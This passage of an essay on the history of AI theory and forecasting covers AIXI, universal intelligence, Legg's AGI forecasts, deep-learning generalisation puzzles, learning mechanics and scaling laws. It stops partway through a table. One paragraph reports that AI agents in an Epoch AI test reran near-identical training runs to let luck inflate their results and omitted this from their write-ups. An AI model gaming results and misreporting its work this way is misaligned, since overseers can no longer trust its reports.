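- *k* is the current step and *m* is the last step of the agent's life.
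- *a*, *o* and *r* are the action, observation and reward at a given step, so [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] is all the reward still to come.
- *q* is a program that might be producing the agent's world. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, output everything it has observed so far and the future under consideration. They run on a reference machine, *U*, an idealised computer that can run any program.
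- *ℓ*(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight.
- Each Σ over *o* and *r* averages over what might happen next, and each max picks the best action in response. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before choosing another.
- arg max means the action that gives the largest total.

Suppose only two programs fit the agent's experience and only the next reward matters. The first is 10 bits long, and in it going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. The second is 13 bits long and reverses these rewards. The shorter program gets eight times the weight, so the expected reward is 8/9 for going left and 1/9 for going right. AIXI goes left, and if no reward comes, it discards the shorter program.

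Legg, who was Hutter's doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn the same idea into a measure of intelligence. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

- *π* is the agent, and Υ(*π*) is its universal intelligence.
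- *μ* is an environment. The sum runs over the set *E* of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on the reference machine, which makes 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) its weight.

One environment might be a game in which the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and gets a reward if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. A more intelligent agent would also keep count, notice if the coins were biased, and change its guess.

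IBM's Deep Blue would score very low on this measure because chess, where it does extremely well, is one fairly complicated environment with a small weight, and it does badly in nearly all the others. A simple program that only records which actions have brought rewards before would score higher. Deep Blue's low score fits the ordinary idea that it is a specialist. If the rules of chess changed, its engineers would have to reprogram it, while Kasparov would still be a strong player.

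Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one with a given output requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these may still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. AIXI has the same problem, because it needs the weights of all the programs that fit its experience. Even with the weights, AIXI would face an extreme combinatorial explosion, because it would have to consider every course of action until the end of its life.

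Researchers can approximate AIXI by considering far fewer possible worlds and sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. Hutter describes a program of this kind that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules. The program showed real generality, but only in small games.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the definition a conscientious effort but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor. Hutter proved that any agent that does better than AIXI in some environments does worse in at least one other. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, and that agents that start with knowledge of Earth would do better here.

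The most damaging objection concerns the reference machine, which sets the language programs are written in and therefore their length. For prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching adds only a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, and so a limited number of extra mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

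Their proof uses a reference machine that gives most of the weight to a world that looks exactly like an ordinary one as long as the agent follows some arbitrary rule. If the agent ever breaks the rule, it gets no reward for the rest of its life. Suppose rewards average between 0 and 1, and the agent starts out 99 percent sure that it lives in this world. It then expects an average reward of at most 0.01 from breaking the rule, so it will obey any rule that it expects to yield more. Because the agent never breaks the rule, it never learns that the punishment isn't real. On a task of predicting random-looking bits, such an agent might get only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

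An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on a measure built on another. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory".

Leike and Hutter acknowledged that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has satisfactorily defined the natural machines that might give sensible results. One could require a short translator to a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. In 2023 Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the reference machine was an unresolved part of the problem, and suggested choosing one that emphasises the kinds of environment people live in. That is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original aim of defining intelligence independently of human beings.

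### Theorems or working programs

By 1990 the mathematical style dominated one of AI's main conferences. In *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (1991) classified 150 of the 160 papers from the 1990 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), leaving out ten that were hard to understand or classify. Of the 150, 104 were about formal models and algorithms, 37 were about complete systems, eight combined the two, and one fitted none of these groups.

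The split resembled the older one between neats and scruffies. About 76 percent of the papers about models gave only abstract examples, such as stacking imaginary blocks, or none at all. The people who built systems usually chose more realistic tasks but rarely showed how well their systems performed. Among papers that described repeated trials on a task, 91 percent of those about models demonstrated performance, compared with 36 percent of those about systems.

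Cohen was most troubled that few papers tested an idea in a way that could prove it wrong. Only 25 of the 150 contained a hypothesis or prediction, even counting informal ones, and only four reported a negative result. One person classified all the papers and nobody checked the work, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a few misjudged papers would not change the overall finding.

In the abstract of an invited lecture at the 1993 AAAI conference, Herbert Simon (1993) complained that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* had drifted from articles about programs to articles that proved theorems. He argued that researchers had learned nearly everything they knew about machine intelligence by building programs and examining how they behaved. In his view, AI was more like molecular biology or geophysics than mathematics, and had no "Three Laws of Motion". He thought too much formalism too soon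 would stifle progress.

Simon still wanted theory, but he thought researchers should find general principles by comparing many programs, as he and Newell had tried to do. Later events mostly supported him, since engineers improved neural networks by experiment well before any theorem explained them. But Cohen's counts are a problem for Simon's case, because the researchers who built whole systems, as he recommended, tested them less often than the theorists tested their algorithms.

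Hutter held nearly the opposite view, that AI had progressed slowly because researchers lacked an agreed formal definition of intelligence. If he was right, agreeing on one should speed up progress. That prediction is untested because the field has never agreed on Hutter's definition or any other.

### Benchmarks in place of agreement

Researchers began to settle arguments with shared tests. John Pierce, the Bell Labs engineer who had declined to make a forecast in 1961, complained in 1969 that people working on speech recognition gained little firm knowledge from it. When the American defence research agency DARPA resumed funding this work in the mid-1980s, it had competing groups work on the same recordings, and government testers scored the results.

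The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says ten words and a program gets one wrong and leaves out another, its error rate is 20 percent. A linguist and a statistician could disagree about how speech works and still see whose program made fewer mistakes. Statistical methods won these comparisons in speech, and many other parts of AI adopted the same way of comparing programs. The University of California, Irvine, began collecting datasets for machine learning in 1987, and in 2010 the ImageNet competition tested programs on sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

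Benchmarks let researchers measure progress without a theory, and gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate. But they worked best for narrow tasks where people could agree on what counted as a right answer. Wang argues that researchers who mean different things by AI have little chance of agreeing on benchmarks for it. A falling word error rate shows that speech recognition is improving, but not how much of intelligence researchers have yet to reproduce.

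Hutter tried to get a general benchmark from theory. In 2006 he started a contest to compress text from Wikipedia, on the grounds that compressing well requires predicting well. If a program gives the next letter a probability of *p*, an efficient code can store that letter in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so better predictions make the file smaller. A letter with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three.

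Engineers now train language models to minimise the same quantity. Legg told Patel that the models' success fitted his thesis, because AIXI is essentially a perfect predictor with search and rewards added. That success is the best evidence that the theory captured something important about intelligence. But AIXI's predictor considers every possible program, and nobody could have deduced from the theory that a neural network trained on web pages would be a good enough substitute, or when anyone would build one.

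### Legg's forecasts

None of these theories gave a date for human-level AI. Forecasters could not plot universal intelligence against time because nobody could calculate it. Hutter was confident that research on universal AI would continue to progress, but wrote that the pace was "virtually impossible to predict".

Legg did give dates, but he based them on trends in computing. He told Patel that he formed his view in about 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He accepted that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, and reasoned that this would give people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use them. He expected that during the 2020s people would be able to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would lead to AGI.

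In December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. Legg's probability distribution had a mean of 2028, and he was 90 percent sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He thought that computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He could not predict that from his trend line, so he also relied on his judgement of neuroscience and machine learning.

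Two of his shorter-term forecasts were a few years too early, but much closer than Simon's had been. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020, and one did so in 2022. At the end of 2011 he predicted that within eight years a single system would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

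Legg has since clarified what he means by reaching the goal. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. It would have to pass a broad set of tests, and then teams with full access would have to search for months without finding a weakness. He expected full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

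In the interview that The Decoder covered, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent, the same odds he had given Patel in 2023 for AGI. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) reported that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance higher, at over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional figure. By then his most likely year, 2025, had passed without AGI, but his range from 2009 still had almost ten years to run. Many people made forecasts in 2009, and some would look good by now through luck alone. But his record does show that someone with a formal theory of intelligence found it of little use for choosing a date, and did fairly well by extending trends and guessing that researchers would find the algorithms.

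## 2012–2026: explaining why deep learning works

Legg had guessed that researchers would find algorithms able to use growing computing power, and in 2012 neural networks became the obvious candidate. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition, where programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. Their network missed on 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Their network had about 60 million weights and had learned from 1.2 million photographs, or one for every fifty weights. Nobody could explain why it had generalised instead of memorising those photographs.

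### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) investigated this puzzle experimentally in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one, so one cat might be labeled a truck and the next a frog. They then trained the same networks in the same way, although the labels no longer had anything to do with what the pictures showed.

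| Network | Training labels | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (designed for images) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (designed for images) | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

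The networks memorised nearly all the random labels, then did no better than guessing on new pictures. Training took only a little longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 percent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. The CIFAR-10 networks also memorised labels for pictures made of random pixels.

The standard account of generalisation could not accommodate this. It held that a model does about as well on new data as on its training data if the set of patterns it could possibly fit is limited. One measure of that set's size is Rademacher complexity. For a task with two categories, label each of *n* pictures +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and call the labels *σ*₁ to *σ*ₙ. Then

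complexity = average over coin tosses of max(*h*) [(1/*n*) Σ *σ*ᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ)],

where *h*(*x*ᵢ) is the label that a particular setting of the weights gives to picture *x*ᵢ, and the max picks the setting that best matches the tosses. If some setting can match any sequence of tosses, the complexity is 1, the highest possible. Zhang and colleagues had in effect measured this and found it close to 1. The trouble for the standard account follows in three steps.

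1. The measure depends on the network and the pictures but ignores the true labels, so it gives the same guarantee whether the labels are true or random.
2. With random labels, the Inception network's accuracy was 90 percentage points lower on new pictures than on the training set. Any valid guarantee has to allow a gap that large.
3. With true labels, the gap was only 14 points. A guarantee that allows 90 can't explain why it was 14.

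Another common explanation was regularisation, the methods engineers use to discourage memorising, such as penalising large weights or randomly cropping the pictures. But the Inception network got 89.05 percent of new pictures right with both methods and 85.75 percent with neither. Regularisation helped, but most of the network's ability to generalise came from something else. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the same puzzle, that deep learning generalises well even though the set of patterns it can fit is not simple.

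Someone who trusted the standard account in 2012 would have been too pessimistic, because they would have expected larger networks to generalise worse. A forecaster who treated the learning-theory bound as a requirement would also have been too pessimistic.

### Whether the puzzle is special to deep learning

Wilson (2025) replied in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this needed new mathematics. His simplest example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that rises steeply with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is that line. The polynomial can also fit pure noise, by using its high powers to pass through every point. So, like a neural network, it can memorise noise and still generalise from orderly data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything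 but is biased towards simple solutions when they fit.

Older theory can handle such a preference if it weighs each hypothesis separately instead of measuring the whole set. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*],

where *n* is the number of training examples and *P* is the weight that the analyst gave this hypothesis before seeing the data. If short descriptions get more weight, a network that one can compress to *C* bits has ln(1/*P*) of roughly 0.69 × *C*.

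With 50,000 examples and a *δ* of 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a test error at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because the labels contain that much information. The formula then allows a gap of more than 100 points, so it correctly guarantees nothing. Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound distinguishes the network that learned from the one that memorised. Wilson cites a 2022 result in which a bound of this kind showed, with 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures.

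Wilson makes a good case that the behaviour isn't unique to neural networks and that theorists had suitable tools decades ago. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, he had already said that the real crisis was a failure to acknowledge progress. But researchers can calculate this guarantee only after training and compressing a network, so they can't use it to predict which untrained networks will turn out to be compressible. Larger networks tend to compress better after training. Wilson calls the reason an open question, but suggests as a partial answer that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise seem to vastly outnumber those that don't. In one experiment, researchers picked weights at random until they found a set that fit the training data, and the resulting network generalised about as well as one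 trained normally.

### The alchemy dispute

One of Zhang's co-authors, Benjamin Recht, shared an award with Ali Rahimi of Google at the main neural network conference in December 2017. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had "become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that researchers had many tricks that worked but few explanations of why they worked.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them. Telescopes came before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before the theory of flight. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and turn to complicated ones only when they become important in practice. He also thought that demanding theory first was dangerous.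 In his view, neural networks were neglected for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked, because nothing guaranteed that training would succeed. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

The two sides were closer than they sounded. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments, not more mathematics. They wanted controlled tests like those in experimental physics, and complained that "empirical" had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they work. As one example, they said they admired batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, but that nobody understood it. As another, they said engineers adjust their networks until the usual training procedure can handle them, so a procedure that reduces training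 error faster may produce a worse network. Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* blamed the problem on teaching, in which newcomers see entire working models but never learn what each part does. The next year, according to the Live Science article *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues proposed removing an algorithm's parts one at a time to see which ones matter.

LeCun's story about the neglected decade is another case of missing theory making people too pessimistic, though the networks of the 1990s also lacked data and computing power. The problem Rahimi complained about affects forecasts differently, because researchers who don't know which part of a method makes it work can't predict whether it will still work when that part changes.

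### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* fifteen months later. The essay describes how general methods had beaten hand-built knowledge, and uses that history to argue against building theories of the mind into programs. Researchers had looked for simple ways to describe space, objects or other agents, and had written those descriptions into their programs. Sutton thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complicated, like the outside world they belong to. He concluded that engineers should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover such things itself, chiefly search and learning. He thought building in knowledge remained tempting partly because researchers find it satisfying.

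The table from the random-label experiment suggests one limit to this advice, which is that a little human knowledge about images helped a lot at the scale of that experiment. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, whose designers built in the assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. The plain network was built without that assumption. All three had between 1.3 and 1.8 million weights and trained on the same 50,000 pictures, but Inception's accuracy on new pictures was 33 percentage points higher than the plain network's.

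The advantage shrinks with more data. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have much less of this assumption built in, but researchers have found that they do about as well as convolutional networks on images when both get the same data, computing power and training methods. Wilson mentions that some trained transformers even follow the assumption more closely than the networks designed around it. These results support Sutton, who was writing about the long run, but we can't tell from his lesson how much data is enough for learning to overtake design.

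Sutton argued against theories of what minds contain, but he did not object to theories of learning. If progress does come mainly from learning on a larger scale, there is more reason to want a theory of learning that predicts the effects of increasing scale.

### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent case that such a theory is on its way. (The first author is Jamie Simon, not the Herbert Simon of the 1957 forecasts.) The fourteen researchers call it "learning mechanics". Just as mechanics in physics explains how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics would explain how training moves a network through the space of its possible weights. It would predict averages, such as the overall error, instead of tracking every weight or proving what happens in the worst case. The researchers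 offer five lines of evidence.

Some simplified networks can be solved exactly. The smallest example has two weights in a row, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by both. Suppose the right answer is to multiply by *s*. If the weights start out small and equal, their product *u* grows at the rate

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

If the product starts at 0.01, it gets halfway to its target in about 0.75 units of time when *s* is 4, and in about 2.3 units when *s* is 1. Larger linear networks, given suitable starting weights, learn each pattern in the data along a separate curve of the same sort, with the strongest patterns first. Real networks also tend to learn simple things before complicated ones. This may be part of why they generalise, if the patterns worth learning are usually stronger than the noise.

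The mathematics also gets easier when a network is infinitely wide, just as the pressure of a gas is easier to predict than the path of each molecule. Theorists found that such networks can behave in two ways, depending on how the starting weights are scaled. In the "lazy" case, each weight barely moves, and the network develops no new internal features. It develops them only in the "rich" case. Theorists solved the lazy case first, and the predictions of a tractable theory were again too pessimistic, often overestimating how many examples real networks need.

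A third line of work consists of simple laws that researchers found by measurement. Scaling laws are the best known, but the clearest example concerns the step size *η* in gradient descent, the usual method of training. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *λ*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηλ*. With *η* = 0.1 and *λ* = 21, that factor is −1.1, so each step overshoots and lands farther from the bottom. This happens whenever the curvature exceeds 2/*η*, which is 20 here. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature typically rises during training until it reaches about this limit, then stays near it without training diverging. Theorists have since explained quite well why it stops at 2/*η*, but they can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

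The fourth line is about the settings that engineers choose before training, and includes the theory's best practical success so far. The fifth is that different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with quite different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text seem to develop more similar internal representations as they improve, though Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this finding depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

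These results make it hard to argue that deep learning has no theory, but they don't form a single theory, since most apply to a simplified network or to one aspect of a real one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that training large models is still more alchemy than science.

### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

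An engineer who trains a network has to choose the learning rate, or step size, *η*. If it is too small, training is very slow, and if it is too large, training fails. Engineers usually try several values, but training a giant language model ten times is too expensive. They also can't just reuse the best value for a small model, because it is normally too large for a wide one. A rough calculation shows why.

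1. Take a unit in the middle of a network that adds up signals from *n* units in the layer below, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose each signal is about 1 in size.
2. The weights start out random, so the contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only as √*n*. Engineers therefore make the starting weights about 1/√*n*, which keeps the sum near 1 at any width.
3. Training does not change the weights at random. It moves all of them in directions that reduce the error, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a common training method, each weight moves by about *η* in a step, and the sum changes by about *η* × *n*.
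4. If the engineer widens the layer from 256 units to 4,096 and leaves *η* alone, each step has sixteen times the effect. Dividing *η* by sixteen restores the original effect.
5. The engineer can therefore write *η* = *η*₀/*n* for such layers, find the best *η*₀ on a cheap narrow model, and use the same *η*₀ for an expensive wide one.

Other layers need different rules. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a full set for networks of any depth and called it the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. Simon and colleagues explain that, in very wide networks, the scalings that keep training from blowing up or stalling lead to one of two outcomes, a lazy one in which features stay frozen or a rich one in which they keep developing. Useful networks need the rich outcome, which determines how the settings should change with width.

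In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues used a rule derived from mathematics to transfer the settings they had tuned on a model with 40 million weights to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published version of GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning cost 7 percent as much as training the large model once. This is a rare case in the field of mathematical theory saving engineers a lot of money.

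Theory only partly explains even this success. The derivation concerns infinitely wide networks, and practical ones are far from that. The transfer depends on the best settings stabilising quickly as width increases, and researchers have only begun to explain why they do. Engineers can also use the rule to train the larger model properly, but not to predict how good it will be.

### The exponents nobody can derive

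How good the larger model will be depends on the scaling law's exponent, which determines how fast error falls as resources grow. A small difference in the exponent can greatly change the compute required. If error is proportional to compute to the power −0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much compute. If the power is −0.05, it takes about a million times as much. With compute growing fivefold a year, the first would take a little over four years and the second nearly nine.

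Engineers measure the exponent by training a series of smaller models. A theory should let them calculate it in advance from the data and the network's design, but Simon and colleagues say no framework can reliably do this in realistic settings. They regard this calculation as a decisive test for any theory of scaling.

Researchers have proposed many explanations for the exponent. One is based on the number of dimensions, or independent ways in which the data can vary. Halving the spacing between examples takes twice as many examples along a line, but 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many in ten dimensions. If error is proportional to the spacing, ten dimensions give an exponent of −0.1 for data, and twenty give −0.05. But this explanation requires an independent way to count the dimensions of something like English. Other researchers think the exponent reflects how common and rare patterns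 are distributed in the data, or how networks pack many features into limited space. The network's design and training method may also matter. In 2026 Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues made some progress by working from the statistics of natural language, but nobody has a method that works in general.

So forecasters can use the curve with little idea why it has that slope. They would have trouble anticipating a change in slope if laboratories began training on a different kind of data.

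### Whether theorists will get there

Simon and colleagues respond to several reasons for doubting that a theory will come or that it would matter. One is that competent people have looked for a theory for decades. They reply that the powerful networks worth studying are recent, that far more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually take decades anyway. These replies are reasonable, but the last could have been made equally well in 1990, and it doesn't help estimate how much longer a theory will take. The group still expects theorists to solve ten listed problems, including the scaling exponents, within the next decade. This is an expert judgement about when people will have ideas, and forecasts of that kind have the worst record in AI.

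A skeptic might also object that the solved examples are far too simple to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues accept that a full explanation is a long way off, but they point to "local theories" that are already useful. The transfer of learning rates supports their claim.

The group is less convincing in answering the objection that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology, and rightly say that all three are necessary. But forecasters of human-level AI want to know about abilities, and by the group's own account learning mechanics is the field farthest from them.

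Others argue that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. The random-label experiment suggests that the need for a theory of data is greater than they imply, because Zhang and colleagues changed only the data, and generalisation disappeared. Any theory of generalisation must therefore include an account of what makes natural images and language learnable, and researchers don't have much of one yet.

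The newest objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that breakthroughs will come from people working with AI. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published some evidence on this (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method people had recently found that has a model teach itself from its own mistakes. The test used two models that had never seen SDPO, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each had a good existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, but no internet access.

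On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but this fell to 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make their methods look better, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". They barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short of the original, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

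This supports Simon and colleagues' reply for the autumn of 2026, but it is weak evidence about the next few years. Epoch tested one invention, and Owen and Bye say that models a year earlier would have done far worse. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that the tasks AI can complete half the time have grown from those that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds in 2022 to those that would take about 12 hours in 2026. He concludes that AI already automates a major part of AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* counters that most such tests cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers, which research often lacks.

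Learning mechanics may be easier to check than its proponents suppose. They insist on numerical predictions that can be refuted by experiments that need little compute, and an AI system that proposed a formula for scaling exponents could test it overnight. Developing this sort of theory might be easier to automate than inventing a new training method.

People working with AI seem to be getting faster. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. But the task was engineering, and faster programming doesn't necessarily help researchers find a correct explanation of why deep learning works.

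### Steam engines and thermodynamics

Like LeCun, Simon and colleagues compare deep learning to the steam engine, which engineers built before thermodynamics existed. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. The comparison is more useful when it includes what engineers could predict in the century between.

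Engine builders could predict quite a lot. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a test engine, varied one thing at a time, and drew up a table of good proportions for engines of different sizes. He roughly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design. These were the kind of simple experiments that Rahimi asked for, and the table served much the same purpose as rules for carrying settings from a small network to a large one. From 1811 the mines of Cornwall published monthly figures for how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. The average roughly tripled in thirty years, and anyone could have plotted the figures and extrapolated the trend.

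But they could not tell how much further engines could improve, or whether some other fluid would work better than steam. Carnot opened his book with these two questions. His answer, in later notation, was that an engine can turn at most a fraction

1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

of its heat into work, where the temperatures count from absolute zero. With a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, or 423 and 313 kelvins, the limit is 26 percent, whatever the fluid. James Watt's engines had managed a few percent. An engineer who knew this could see that there was plenty of room for improvement, that hotter steam was the way to get it, and that the improvement would eventually stop.

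Carnot's 1824 theory could not predict when metalworkers would make boilers strong enough for hotter steam, or that the first public railway to use steam locomotives would open the next year. Hardly anyone read his book in its first decade, and engines kept improving without it.

A mature learning mechanics could help AI forecasters in a similar way. It might let them calculate the slope of a scaling law before anyone trains a model, tell when the slope is about to change, and perhaps put a limit on how much a model can learn from a given amount of data. That would reduce their uncertainty and remove one source of bias, since people would have less reason to treat an unexplained method as a dead end or an unexplained trend as permanent.

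The comparison with steam engines fails on measurement, which matters most for human-level AI. Steam engineers agreed on what an engine was for and could measure its work in pounds of water raised by one foot. A theory of training would predict how well a network guesses the next word, but there is no agreed way to convert that into a measure of intelligence. Simon and colleagues hope that the principles of learning in networks will also shed light on the brain. Those principles may do so, but a theory of training would not by itself be a theory of mind. To predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster would still have to know which abilities come with a given prediction error, which of them human-level AI requires, and when someone will pay for the computers.

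## 2017–2026: scaling laws and trend lines in place of theory

Before spending millions of dollars on training a model, a laboratory wants to know how good the model will be. Theorists could not predict this, so engineers measured small models and extrapolated from the results. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks to translate, transcribe speech, classify images and predict text. In each case, error fell roughly as a power of the amount of training data, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Forecasters came to rely on such lines to predict first a model's error and later its abilities.

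### A law revised within two years

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found trend lines for transformers. They measured loss, which is the average of ln(1/*p*) over many tokens (words or parts of words), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token when predicting it from the text before. Loss fell smoothly with more weights, more text or more compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of weights cut loss by about 5 percent. Whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide had little effect.

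Kaplan and colleagues also concluded from the curves that a laboratory with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several laboratories did roughly that. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

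For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which was trained with about as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on most tasks and scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

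The earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan's group used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. Engineers lower the learning rate gradually during training, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as the text runs out. The fixed schedule made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it was, so the need for text seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does. The group's models were also mostly small, and the trend line bends slightly at larger sizes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the later advice.

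Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

- *L* is the loss at the end of training.
- *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next.
- *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
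- *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.
- *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that make the formula fit the measurements.

The constants in this formula were wrong as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and got a different fit. Hoffmann's group confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Their margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Their constants also implied that a model should see about 70 tokens per weight, although they had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants agree with 20:

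*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

Putting Gopher and Chinchilla into the corrected formula shows why the smaller model won.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, *N* | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, *D* | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
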